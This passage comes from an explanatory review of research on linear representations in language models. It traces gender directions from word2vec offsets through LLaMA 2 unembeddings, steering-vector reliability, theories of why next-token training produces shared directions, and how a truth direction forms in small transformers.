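The average cosine between offsets rose from 0.207 to 0.242, and it rose for all 18 translation directions. Yang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on 40 of the word pairs to tell the two languages apart, and tested them on the other 40. Average accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, although it fell slightly for French and Spanish.

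The consistent increase supports the theory, but the last nonlinear function explains only a small part of why the offsets aren't parallel, since 0.242 is still far from 1. The test is also indirect, because the proof compares numbers immediately before and after a nonlinear function, while the experiment compares the outputs of two versions of a layer that also does other things.

The classifiers can be accurate despite these low cosines because they combine many pairs, which reveals the shared direction much better than a single offset does. Combining ten pairs, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, has the same benefit.

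### Simple statistics before complex ones

Word2vec learns from pairs of words, but a language model predicts the next word from many earlier ones. Yao, Hang and Xu studied how this affects the vectors a language model assigns to words before it processes their context (*Context Staircase*, 2026). The simplest statistic about "queen" is which words tend to come next when the earlier text contains it. A more complex one is how those words change when the earlier text also contains "chess".

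They found that the vectors reflect simple statistics first and complex ones later. In a network trained to add numbers, the vectors for the numbers first formed an ordered line, and odd and even numbers separated only afterwards. The explanation again depends on small starting values. A statistic that involves more context words affects training through a product of more vectors, so if the vectors' entries are around 0.01, each extra factor makes the effect about a hundred times weaker. This difference disappears as the vectors grow.

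Yao and colleagues extended the analysis to the training of a real language model, but they didn't test gender. If their result also holds for gender, the general difference between "king" and "queen" should appear in the vectors before exceptions that depend on context, such as the queen in chess.

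## Gender directions in large language models

The vectors that a language model gives to words before processing their context are only one of the places where it can encode gender. Current models are transformers, which cut a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers. A gender direction could exist in three places:

1. The input embedding gives each token a fixed vector, as word2vec does. "Queen" starts with the same vector in a sentence about bees as in one about Parliament.
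2. The intermediate layers update each token's vector with information from the text before it, so the two queens soon have different vectors.
3. The unembedding holds one fixed vector for every token that could come next. The model compares its final vector with all of them, and the tokens with the largest dot products become the most probable.

A token's vector also comes to represent something different as it passes through the layers. In "Long live the", the last token's vector starts out representing "the" and ends up predicting "king". A gender direction in the input embedding therefore distinguishes between input words, while one in the last layer distinguishes between possible next words. The layers transform the vectors even in models, such as Google's Gemma, that use one table for both the input embedding and the unembedding. So the near-chance score that Fournier and colleagues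 found for GPT-2's input vectors doesn't settle whether gender offsets are parallel elsewhere in the model.

Lee and colleagues point out that the main mathematical results about directions in language models apply only to the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers. For sentiment and toxicity, both reading a direction and adding it work best in the middle layers and less well towards the end, and nobody has fully explained why.

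### Gender as a contrast between next words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave exact definitions of the three claims about directions for the last step of a language model. Write λ for the final vector, which depends on the text so far, and γ(y) for the unembedding of a possible next token y. The probability of y is proportional to

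exp(λ · γ(y)).

The definitions start from pairs of words that differ only in gender, such as "king" and "queen". The subspace claim is that the offsets γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) point in the same direction, g, though their lengths may differ.

The measurement claim then follows from the formula for the probabilities. In the ratio of two probabilities, everything except the two words' own scores cancels:

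log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If a pair's offset is a times g, the log odds of the feminine word are a(λ · g). Projecting λ onto g therefore gives the log odds for every pair, up to a factor a that may differ between pairs.

For the intervention claim, Park and colleagues compare texts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". A direction l is an intervention direction for gender if adding it to λ makes feminine words more likely relative to their masculine partners but doesn't change contrasts for causally separable concepts. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely. Gender and language are, because "king", "queen", *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations of gender with English and French. In symbols, l · g must be positive, and l · f must be zero for the unembedding direction f of every concept causally separable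 from gender.

The right direction to add is therefore not necessarily g itself. Here is an invented unembedding with two numbers per word:

| Word | Unembedding | Change in score after adding (1, 0) | Change in score after adding (1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| *roi* | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| *reine* | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The gender offset is (1, 0) in both languages. Adding it to λ raises the log odds of "queen" against "king" by 1, but it also raises the log odds of *roi* against "king" by 1, so the model becomes more likely to write in French. Adding (1, −1) instead has the same effect on gender without making French more likely.

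### Rescaling by the spread of the vocabulary

Checking a direction against every other concept would be impossible, so Park and colleagues make a simplifying assumption. If someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French should give almost no information about whether it is masculine. Under this assumption they can calculate the intervention direction from Σ, the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, which records how much each coordinate varies and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together:

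l = Σ⁻¹g.

For the four invented words, Σ⁻¹(1, 0) is (4, −4), which points the same way as (1, −1).

The same matrix gives a new inner product, u · Σ⁻¹v, which replaces the dot product when comparing two unembedding directions. This is equivalent to whitening the space, which means rescaling it so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. In the whitened space, the gender and French directions of the example are perpendicular, and the direction for reading gender is also the direction for changing it.

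Park and colleagues need a rule like this because, as in word2vec, training doesn't determine the ordinary angles between vectors. A change in λ can cancel any stretching of the unembeddings. Their rule isn't unique either, because the theory leaves one free number per dimension. They had no principle for choosing these numbers, so they took the simplest option.

### From "king" to "queen" in LLaMA 2

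They tested the definitions on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Most of the 27 concepts came from BATS. Gender had only 11 word pairs because each word had to be a single token. LLaMA 2 splits "princess", for example, into "prin" and "cess".

For each pair, they averaged the offsets of all the other pairs and projected the pair's own offset onto that average. Leaving out the tested pair avoids the circularity of Ethayarajh's earlier test with average offsets. For gender and 25 other concepts, the offsets were much better aligned than those of 100,000 random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, such as "bus" and "seats".

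In the test of measurement, the French–Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages. The gender direction served only as a control and, as expected, did not separate them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the gender direction can be used to identify a person's gender from a text.

Park and colleagues applied the intervention to 15 sentence openings for which "king" was the most probable next word, such as "Long live the" and "The lion is the". Adding the gender direction raised the log odds of "queen" against "king" but hardly changed those of "King" against "king". Adding a capitalisation direction raised the log odds of "King" against "king" but hardly changed those of "queen" against "king". The French–Spanish direction affected neither.

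For the prompt "Long live the", adding l at a strength of 0.2 made "queen" the most probable next word. At 0.4, the top five were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". "Lady", "woman" and "women" hardly fit the phrase, but they ranked high because adding l raises the score of every feminine word, regardless of context.

Another opening was "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a". At an intervention strength of 0.2, the most probable next token was "her", which Park and colleagues count as a feminine result. But "her" was already among the top five tokens before the intervention, and a pronoun makes no sense after "a". The token was probably the beginning of "hereditary", and the intervention may have raised its probability only because "hereditary" and the pronoun share that token.

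The experiment is also less demanding than 15 sentences suggest. Since the change comes immediately before the output, the log odds of "queen" against "king" shift by

strength × l · (γ(queen) − γ(king)),

which is the same for every sentence. The result shows that l has a positive dot product with this offset and almost none with the offset from "king" to "King". If king/queen was one of the 11 pairs, as seems likely, the direction was also partly fitted to the contrast on which it was tested. And the intervention comes too late to affect how the model processes the text. At the higher strengths, "The prince matured and eventually became the" leads to "queen", although "prince" is still in the sentence.

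The method also depends on finding suitable word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) argues that a concept like truthfulness has no such pairs, and that one pair can fit several concepts. For example, going from "king" to "queen" changes the gender but is also a step down in playing-card rank. Averaging over pairs such as actor/actress should remove most of this ambiguity for gender.

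### Random concepts that look perpendicular

Park and colleagues also found that, after whitening, most of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular to one another. They took this as evidence that the new inner product reflects meaning. Two posts on the forum LessWrong, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that almost any set of concepts would give the same result.

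*Intricacies* mainly criticizes a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the approach to categories such as "mammal" and "animal". If a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular. The geometry described in the follow-up paper then holds even for made-up categories. *Intricacies* calls the tokens a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes", and shows that these categories satisfy the follow-up paper's theorem.

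Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B, their typical cosine is about 0.02. In the posts' experiments, categories made of random words looked as perpendicular as the real ones. Categories in an untrained unembedding also did, as did joy and sadness, which one might expect to be opposites.

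One of the follow-up paper's authors replied under the first post that the plot for joy and sadness had not included an estimate of the direction for joy, and that the cosine between the two was 0.22 when it did. The author conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines and described new ones. Randomly shuffled unembeddings still gave perpendicular directions, because every member of a small category is also a member of the larger one. When the two categories were estimated from separate data, the directions stayed perpendicular for the real unembeddings but not for the shuffled ones. The critics called the new controls much better but still had doubts about using such directions for steering.

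This exchange was about hierarchies. Applied to gender, the criticism means that a near-zero value between the gender direction and, say, the capitalisation direction is weak evidence. But it doesn't explain why the offsets of different gender pairs line up. If anything, it makes their alignment more striking, because offsets between unrelated tokens should also be nearly perpendicular.

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether the particular directions in Σ help carry a concept from one language to another. They compared whitening by Σ with whitening by fake matrices with the same amounts of spread in random directions. Over 17 models and four language pairs, the real matrix beat an alignment without whitening 50.3% of the time, and the fake ones beat it 51.0% of the time. The meaning that Σ is supposed to capture therefore gave no advantage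 on this task. The researchers pooled 27 concepts, including gender, and didn't test whether whitening separates gender from other contrasts within one language.

### Different directions for reading and writing

Acharya and colleagues also compared unembedding offsets with offsets between the final-layer vectors that models produce for single words. The final-layer offsets leaned towards directions in which the vocabulary varies little. In the four models whose unembeddings they examined, the unembedding offsets leaned towards directions in which it varies a lot. A gender direction found in one set of vectors is therefore a poor estimate of the gender direction in the other, even though the model combines the two sets at its last step.

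Park and colleagues' formula may explain some of this, since multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks a vector along directions with a large spread and stretches it along those with a small one. In the invented example, the direction in which the four words vary most accounts for 72% of the squared length of the unembedding offset (1, 0), but only 5% of that of the intervention direction (1, −1).

The difference could matter for interventions. Acharya and colleagues took directions for up to 27 concepts, one of them gender, and split each into parts. One part lay in the tenth of the directions with the most spread, and another in the tenth with the least. They added each part separately at four layers, from halfway through the model to near its end, and measured the damage to the model's predictions on ten Wikipedia passages. These are the average increases in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model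 predicts a text:

| Model | Strength | High-spread part | Low-spread part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 383% | 223% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10 | 11% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | about 18,000% | about 59,000% |

In the Gemma and Llama models, the high-spread part did more damage. Acharya and colleagues think it interferes with grammar, because in six of eight models classifiers identified parts of speech better from the high-spread directions. The pattern did not hold for Qwen and Mistral. Acharya and colleagues also chose which strengths to report after seeing the results, and the strengths aren't comparable between models. The table shows how much damage an intervention inside a model can do, since a perplexity increase of several hundred per cent means the model no longer predicts ordinary text well. It doesn't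 show how much of that damage a gender direction would cause, or how strongly a gender direction would change the gender of the words produced.

### Linear maps between layers

A relation can also be linear without a constant offset. Lee and colleagues describe work by Hernandez and colleagues (2024) and Merullo and colleagues (2025) on maps of the form

o = Ws + b,

where s is the vector of a subject, such as a country, in an intermediate layer, and o is the vector of the related object, such as its capital, in the last layer. If W leaves every vector unchanged, the map reduces to adding the fixed offset b. Any other W makes the step depend on the starting word. Since a general matrix can represent family relations that no fixed offset can, success with such a map is weaker evidence for a single direction than parallel offsets would be.

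Hernandez and colleagues found that a linear map worked well for countries and their capitals but poorly for companies and their chief executives, although the model had learned both relations well. So a model can answer questions about a relation correctly without representing it linearly.

Merullo and colleagues found that linear maps in GPT-J and OLMo 7B tended to work when the related words often appeared together in the training data. Common family words often appear together, so linear maps should work for them too. But this extrapolates from other relations, and appearing together often may not be what makes the maps work.

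### When adding a direction fails

Steering usually means adding a vector to a model's intermediate layers as it generates text. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, published online in February 2026), Braun investigated why this works for some behaviours and not others, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about assistant behaviour and personality. To get the steering vector for each set, Braun subtracted the model's internal vectors for answers that don't show the behaviour from those for answers that do, then averaged the differences.

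Earlier work found that steering vectors often have the intended effect on average, but do nothing for some prompts and have the opposite effect on others. In Braun's tests, steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Researchers measure the same property when they compare the offsets of gender pairs.

When differences point in less similar directions, adding their average moves a typical example further sideways for each unit it moves forwards. If many differences each have a length of 1 and their average cosine with each other is 0.9, adding their average moves a typical example 0.9 units in the direction of its own difference and 0.3 units sideways. If the average cosine is only 0.2, the example moves 0.2 units forwards and 0.4 units sideways. Making the vector five times as long restores the full step forwards, but the example then also moves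 two units sideways, with unpredictable effects on the text. The ten pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used have an average cosine of 0.5, which is between these cases.

Braun's second predictor was how well the two kinds of answer separate along the steering direction. If they overlap heavily, no single step can work for every prompt, because one may already be on the target side while another needs a much larger step.

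Braun also made steering vectors from seven styles of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. So even if adding a gender direction works, it may not be the only direction that works, or the one the model normally uses.

Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence is a set of correlations in one model, and the questions weren't about gendered words. If the conclusion also holds for gender, steering should be easiest among words whose gender offsets are most nearly parallel, and hardest where the offset depends on the kind of word.

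### What would refute the hypothesis

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent every feature as a direction. Circular representations of months and days count against it. The weak version holds that models represent some features as directions. In a September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues object that no experiment can refute the weak version, because its defenders can treat any feature that isn't represented as a direction as an exception.

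They propose that each claim name a model, a place in it, a feature, a set of data and an acceptable error. They also separate two claims that are often confused:

- The model forms a linear representation if some linear readout, Wv + b, recovers the feature from the vectors v with no more than the acceptable average error.
- The model uses the representation if a specified change to v changes the output in the corresponding way.

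One testable claim about gender, for example, would be that a linear readout from layer 15 of a particular model can identify the subject's gender in Wikipedia biographies with an error rate of at most 5%. The claim is false if no linear readout can do this. Even if one can, only an intervention can test whether the model uses the information.

Whether researchers find a linear representation also depends on which feature they test. Lee and colleagues contrast Park and colleagues' step from "king" to "queen" with a gender-bias feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic researchers studied with sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question, and". Finding that a model represents one of these features linearly doesn't show that it represents the other that way. Testing a poorly chosen feature can also hide a linear representation. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear readouts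 identified a piece as black or white with 62–75% accuracy, but as "mine" or "yours" with 99% accuracy.

The proposal's claims are testable only if the data are broad enough. Some linear readout can perfectly sort almost any 22 vectors in 4,096 dimensions into any two groups, so Park and colleagues' 11 gender pairs alone could not refute the first claim. The first claim also does not require parallel offsets, as the two-dimensional examples showed.

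*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, September 2026) raises a further problem. Researchers often compare a steering vector with the weights of a linear readout by calculating their cosine, but the two respond differently to a change of coordinates. Suppose both are (1, 1). If we double the first coordinate of every vector in the model, the steering vector becomes (2, 1). We must then halve the readout's first weight to keep its output the same, so the readout becomes (0.5, 1). The cosine drops from 1 to 0.8, although the model's behaviour has not changed.

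Adding and removing a gender direction also rest on different assumptions. The direction's length and sign matter when it is added, but only the line along which it lies matters when it is removed. Evidence from the two procedures may therefore seem to support the same claim when it supports two different ones.

Attention, the part of a transformer layer that moves information between positions, takes dot products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. A linear change of coordinates in the queries can be undone in the keys, so the model still computes exactly the same function. Yao, Li and Liu conclude that ordinary angles among queries or among keys are not properties of the model. A cosine of 0.9 between two gender offsets in the queries or in the keys would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, though exactly parallel offsets would remain parallel. This change doesn't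 affect the main vectors that pass from layer to layer, so it doesn't rule out comparing angles there.

The unembeddings can also be stretched without changing the model's output. Park and colleagues' inner product, u · Σ⁻¹v, stays the same because the change in Σ cancels the change in the vectors. The whitened cosine between the man/woman and king/queen offsets is therefore the same in every equivalent version of the model. This invariance is a better reason for whitening than the observation that different concepts are perpendicular after whitening, because it doesn't depend on how random concepts behave.

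## Why next-word training may produce the same directions

In word2vec, the gender direction reflects how often single words appear near "queen" compared with "king". A language model learns from a similar comparison, except that the whole preceding text takes the place of the single context word. Its last step, the softmax, gives the formula for the log odds that Park and colleagues used:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)),

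where λ is the text's final vector and γ(queen) is the unembedding of "queen". To predict well, the model needs text vectors and unembedding offsets whose dot products match the log odds in its training text.

### One shift for several pairs

Suppose that changing the subject of a text from a man to a woman adds 4 to the log odds of the feminine word in three pairs:

| Pair | Log odds, text about a man | Log odds, text about a woman | Unembedding offset |
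| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| king/queen | −3 | 1 | (2, −1) |
| actor/actress | −2.5 | 1.5 | (2, −0.5) |
| waiter/waitress | −1 | 3 | (2, 1) |

The offsets in the last column produce all these log odds if the text's vector is (−1, 1) for a man and (1, 1) for a woman. Changing the subject from a man to a woman adds (2, 0) to the text's vector, and the dot product of (2, 0) with every offset is 4. The model can therefore use one direction to represent the subject's gender for all three pairs and doesn't need a separate adjustment for each.

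The offsets still aren't parallel. The first and last have a cosine of only 0.6, because their second numbers encode how common the feminine word is regardless of the subject. Equal shifts in log odds between two texts determine only the part of each offset that lies along the difference between the two text vectors. The whole offsets are parallel if the ratio between the pairs' log odds is the same after every text and the text vectors span the space. This is the same ratio argument as for word2vec, with texts in place of context words.

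*All or None* (2024) studies the reverse implication, from parallel structures in a model's vectors to symmetries in its next-token probabilities. If the offsets for king/queen and man/woman are exactly parallel, any text that makes "queen" more likely than "king" must also make "woman" more likely than "man". Real text doesn't always follow this rule. For example, "queen" is more likely than "king" after "The bishop captured the", because nobody captures a king in chess, but this gives no reason to expect "woman" over "man". A model that predicts both pairs correctly therefore can't have exactly parallel offsets in its unembedding.

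### Hidden concepts behind the text

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) model the next word as depending on hidden yes-or-no concepts such as gender and royalty. The text "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open. The probabilities of the open concepts' values depend only on the settled concepts, and the full set of values determines the word, here "king" or "queen". Every combination of values has its own word, so m concepts give 2ᵐ words. A text can settle each concept either way or leave it open, which gives 3ᵐ kinds of text. Each word and each kind of text has its own trainable vector, and the model has no built-in link between the vectors for "king" and "queen".

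Their first theorem assumes that after every text that leaves gender open, the model gives all masculine–feminine pairs the same log odds, equal to the overall log odds of masculine against feminine. All the gender offsets then have the same dot product with each of these texts' vectors, so they are identical within the space that the vectors span, though they may differ outside it. The assumption holds if the concepts are independent and the model has learned the correct probabilities. A more general version allows gender to depend directly on n other concepts, in which case the relevant parts of the offsets lie in a space of at most 2ⁿ dimensions. If gender depended only on royalty, there could be two gender directions instead of one.

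The theorem explains little about how a model separates the genders. If masculine and feminine words are equally likely, the log odds are zero, so the parts of the offsets that the theorem covers are also zero and have no direction. Texts that settle gender are the informative ones, but in this model, words of the wrong gender have a probability of exactly zero after such a text, so the log odds are infinite and the proof no longer applies.

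### What gradient descent adds

For texts that settle gender, Jiang and colleagues rely on the way gradient descent approaches a target it can never reach. Take two texts that settle nothing else, with vector f₁ if the next word must be feminine and f₀ if it must be masculine. For a pair with offset o, the simplified loss is

exp(−o · f₁) + exp(o · f₀).

Making o · f₁ more positive and o · f₀ more negative always lowers the loss, so the offset keeps growing. Every pair has the same loss, and all the offsets converge towards the same direction. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the two text vectors stay fixed, the cosine between any two gender offsets approaches 1. Their proof uses an earlier result that, for classifiers, gradient descent on this kind of loss converges to the boundary with the widest margin.

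Suppose f₁ is (1, 0, 0) and f₀ is (−1, 0, 0), and two gender offsets start at (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so their cosine is 0. Training changes only the first number in each offset. When both first numbers reach 3, the cosine is 0.9, and when they reach 10, it is 0.99. The offsets still differ as much as they did at the start, but the part they share is now much larger than the difference. Getting there can take a very long time because growth slows as the loss shrinks. With a small, fixed learning rate, reaching 10 takes over 1,000 times as long as reaching 3.

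A further theorem covers the case where the text vectors change too. If all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long, the step from f₀ to f₁ also becomes parallel to the gender offsets. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions roughly meet this condition. The theorem predicts that the direction for reading gender and the direction for changing it are the same. This fits poorly with the different leanings that Acharya and colleagues later found in the two sets of vectors.

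Both theorems about gradient descent cover only a small part of the training problem. Jiang and colleagues argue that this part dominates because probabilities near zero require the largest offsets. In real text, however, the subject's gender rarely rules out a word completely. For example, "king" is a reasonable next word after "She married the", even though the subject is a woman. When the log odds are finite, the offsets need not grow forever, and the initial differences may remain visible.

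The range of texts also matters. In an illustration with three concepts, training on too few kinds of text made the offset for one concept depend on the value of another, and training on a fuller set removed the dependence. These proofs, too, apply only to the last layer.

### Simulations and LLaMA 2

To test the theory without its restrictions, Jiang and colleagues simulated three to seven concepts with random dependencies between them. They gave the vectors one dimension per concept and trained them on all the possible kinds of text. The average cosine between offsets for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1.00 for words and between 0.97 and 0.99 for texts. Because the concepts weren't independent, matching log odds alone can't explain these high cosines. The offsets were also largely parallel when training used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and when it used only some of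 the possible kinds of text. When some combinations of concepts had no word, the word offsets stayed reasonably parallel, but the text offsets became less parallel.

The simulated dependencies were mild, though. Each concept had a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 given the concepts it depended on, so its log odds lay between −0.85 and 0.85. Texts that determined a concept pushed its log odds towards infinity. This contrast favours the shared direction, and real text may favour it less.

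Jiang and colleagues then checked whether text vectors and unembeddings match in LLaMA 2. They used translated passages from books in four pairs of languages, because pairs of natural texts that differ only in gender are hard to find. They compared the average difference between the final vectors of each language pair with the average unembedding offsets for Park and colleagues' 27 concepts. The text differences aligned better with matching language concepts than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. The tests support the predicted match for languages, but they don't show that changing a text's subject from a man to a woman moves its vector along the gender direction.

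*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) also assumes hidden concepts, and relates a text's vector linearly to the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given that text. The vector for a text about "Alex" could then lie between those for texts about "my uncle" and "my aunt", because the person's gender would be less certain.

### Which words can follow which texts

In Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, the explanation needs no hidden concepts. The analysis treats the vector of every text and every word as freely adjustable. It then asks which table of text statistics these vectors factorise after very long training. The relevant table has a 1 if a word ever follows a text in the training data and a 0 if it never does. Here is an invented example:

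| Text | man | woman | king | queen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "He is a" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "She is a" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "The ruler is a" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "The commoner is a" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting each text's average then turns every 1 into ½ and every 0 into −½. How often a word follows a text stops mattering, because training can always reduce the loss by lowering the scores of words that never follow it. These words come to dominate the geometry, as in the theory of Jiang and colleagues. The exact limit of training is a related table of scores, but Zhao and Thrampoulidis use the centred table of ones and zeros in its place. Earlier work justified this by proof in symmetric cases and by experiment in others.

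The example splits into two equally strong components, one for gender and one for royalty, and the two gender offsets are identical. Adding four texts that each allow only one of the words, such as "The king's wife is the" for "queen", introduces an interaction term, because each text determines gender and royalty together. The cosine between the gender offsets then falls to 0.27 if the embedding keeps every component, but stays at 1 if it keeps only the two strongest.

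Zhao and Thrampoulidis built such tables from real text, for 1,000 tokens and 10,000 short contexts from a collection of children's stories and another of Wikipedia articles. Single components seldom had a clear meaning, but combinations of five to seven did. Words with the same pattern of positive and negative values on those components formed groups such as past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. Using more components gave narrower groups, much as "animal" narrows to "mammal" and then to "feline".

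Most of these groups were grammatical. The analysis identifies groups but does not measure offsets, and two words can share a pattern of signs without having parallel offsets to their partners. Gender could still be a combination of several components, as Karkada and colleagues found for relations in word2vec.

The stronger components also appear first. For squared error, this follows from the same mathematics as the stepwise learning in word2vec. For the loss that language models use, Zhao and Thrampoulidis observed this order but didn't prove it. Their two-layer transformer separated animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data, while distinctions such as "lives in water" appeared between the 40th and the 200th.

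The analysis assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, but real models have fewer. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that having fewer dimensions affects the path of training as well as the final result. With D dimensions, one small training step can change the table of scores only by a combination of at most 2D independent patterns. The change that would reduce the loss fastest typically requires more than 2D patterns, so a real model can't make exactly that change.

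*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from realistic training. The researchers examined two language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 stages of training. For 12 properties, such as part of speech and type of noun, they trained linear classifiers to find the directions that encode each property. They then measured how strongly small changes along those directions affected the next-word loss, compared with changes along directions from classifiers trained on random labels. For 11 properties in the smaller model and nine in the larger one, this sensitivity first peaked before the classifiers improved fastest. This order is consistent with next-word prediction helping to create the directions, although timing alone can't establish the cause. The study didn't test gender.

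### Linear relations and word frequency

The theories suggest that directions should be common, yet some relations in trained models are much more linear than others. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared this variation with the text used in pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. They studied GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, whose training data are public, with 25 factual relations such as countries and their capitals, or people and their mothers. (They dropped one relation from the analysis because 74% of its answers were "Antarctica".)

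For each relation, they used eight examples to fit a linear map from subjects to answers, as Hernandez and colleagues had done. They then used the map to edit the subject's vector, for example to make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. They measured linearity mainly by the share of edits that succeeded.

In the OLMo models, this share had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and the answer appeared in the same training sequence. The correlations with the separate frequencies of subjects and answers were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. The share of successful edits was consistently above 90% for relations whose pairs had co-occurred often enough on average:

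| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
| --- | --- |
| OLMo 7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | about 4,000 |

The thresholds held at every stage of OLMo's training that Merullo and colleagues examined. Relations with frequent pairs already had good linear maps after 41 billion of the two trillion training tokens. Some relations below the thresholds also had good maps, so the thresholds aren't minimum requirements. A model can also know a relation without having a good linear map for it. For example, stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. OLMo 7B answered 84% of questions about them correctly after seeing five examples, but only 44% of edits succeeded.

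Common family words should be far above all three thresholds, so the result can't explain differences among frequent family pairs. It may not even apply to these words, since the person–mother relation links named people, not the words "father" and "mother". For eight commonsense relations, such as the one between a fruit and the colour of its skin, the correlation was only 0.42.

Word2vec still solved most analogies after Chiang and colleagues deleted the sentences containing both words of a pair, which is another reason not to treat co-occurrence as the cause. "Aunt" can still appear near "she" after such a deletion, but a model can hardly learn who runs a company from text that never mentions the company and its chief executive together. Co-occurrence may therefore matter more for facts about particular people and places than for gender. It may also indicate that the text covers a relation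 well in other ways. Deciding between these explanations in a language model would require removing the sentences that contain both words and retraining the model, which Merullo and colleagues ruled out because of the cost.

### How a small transformer forms a truth direction

Researchers have traced how a direction forms inside a transformer for one other concept, truth. Many language models have a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) that it arises because false statements tend to appear together, so recognising one helps to predict the next. In a collection of news articles with labelled events, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

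They built a simple version of this situation in which each training example contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Either both attributes are correct or both are random. A model that detects an error in the first attribute can therefore be less confident that the second will be correct.

A transformer with one layer can do this in three steps:

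1. For "France", it adds the expected answer, "Paris", and subtracts "France".
2. For the attribute that follows, it adds the matching subject and subtracts the attribute. "Paris" therefore adds "France" and subtracts "Paris", and everything cancels. "Rome" adds "Italy" and subtracts "Rome", which leaves four terms that don't cancel.
3. A normalisation step scales the result to a standard length.

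The third step creates the linear direction. Suppose every vector also has a constant part of length 1, and that the uncancelled terms in a false statement have length 2 and are perpendicular to it. Before scaling, the constant part is the same for true and false statements, and the uncancelled terms point in different directions for different false statements. Scaling each vector to length 1 leaves the constant part at 1 for true statements but reduces it to 0.45 for false ones, so a threshold of 0.7 separates them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in their simplest model, no linear boundary separates true from false without normalisation, but one does with it. Scaling also makes the model more confident in its next answer after a true statement.

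A less restricted version, trained on examples of which 99% were true, memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. The truth direction appeared suddenly after about 7,500 batches. Small transformers trained on sentences about real facts followed the same sequence.

Gender and truth can both help to predict later words. A single word such as "she" or "aunt" can reveal gender, but judging whether "The capital of France is Rome" is true requires comparing several words. A truth direction must therefore come from comparisons made inside the model, which the explanations based on pairs of words don't cover.

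Ravfogel and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, two false sentences before a question made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely than two true ones did. Adding the difference between the average vectors for true and false statements at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely again. These results show that the truth direction affects the model's predictions, but not that it formed through the cancellation found in the small transformer. The researchers don't claim that large models use the same mechanism.
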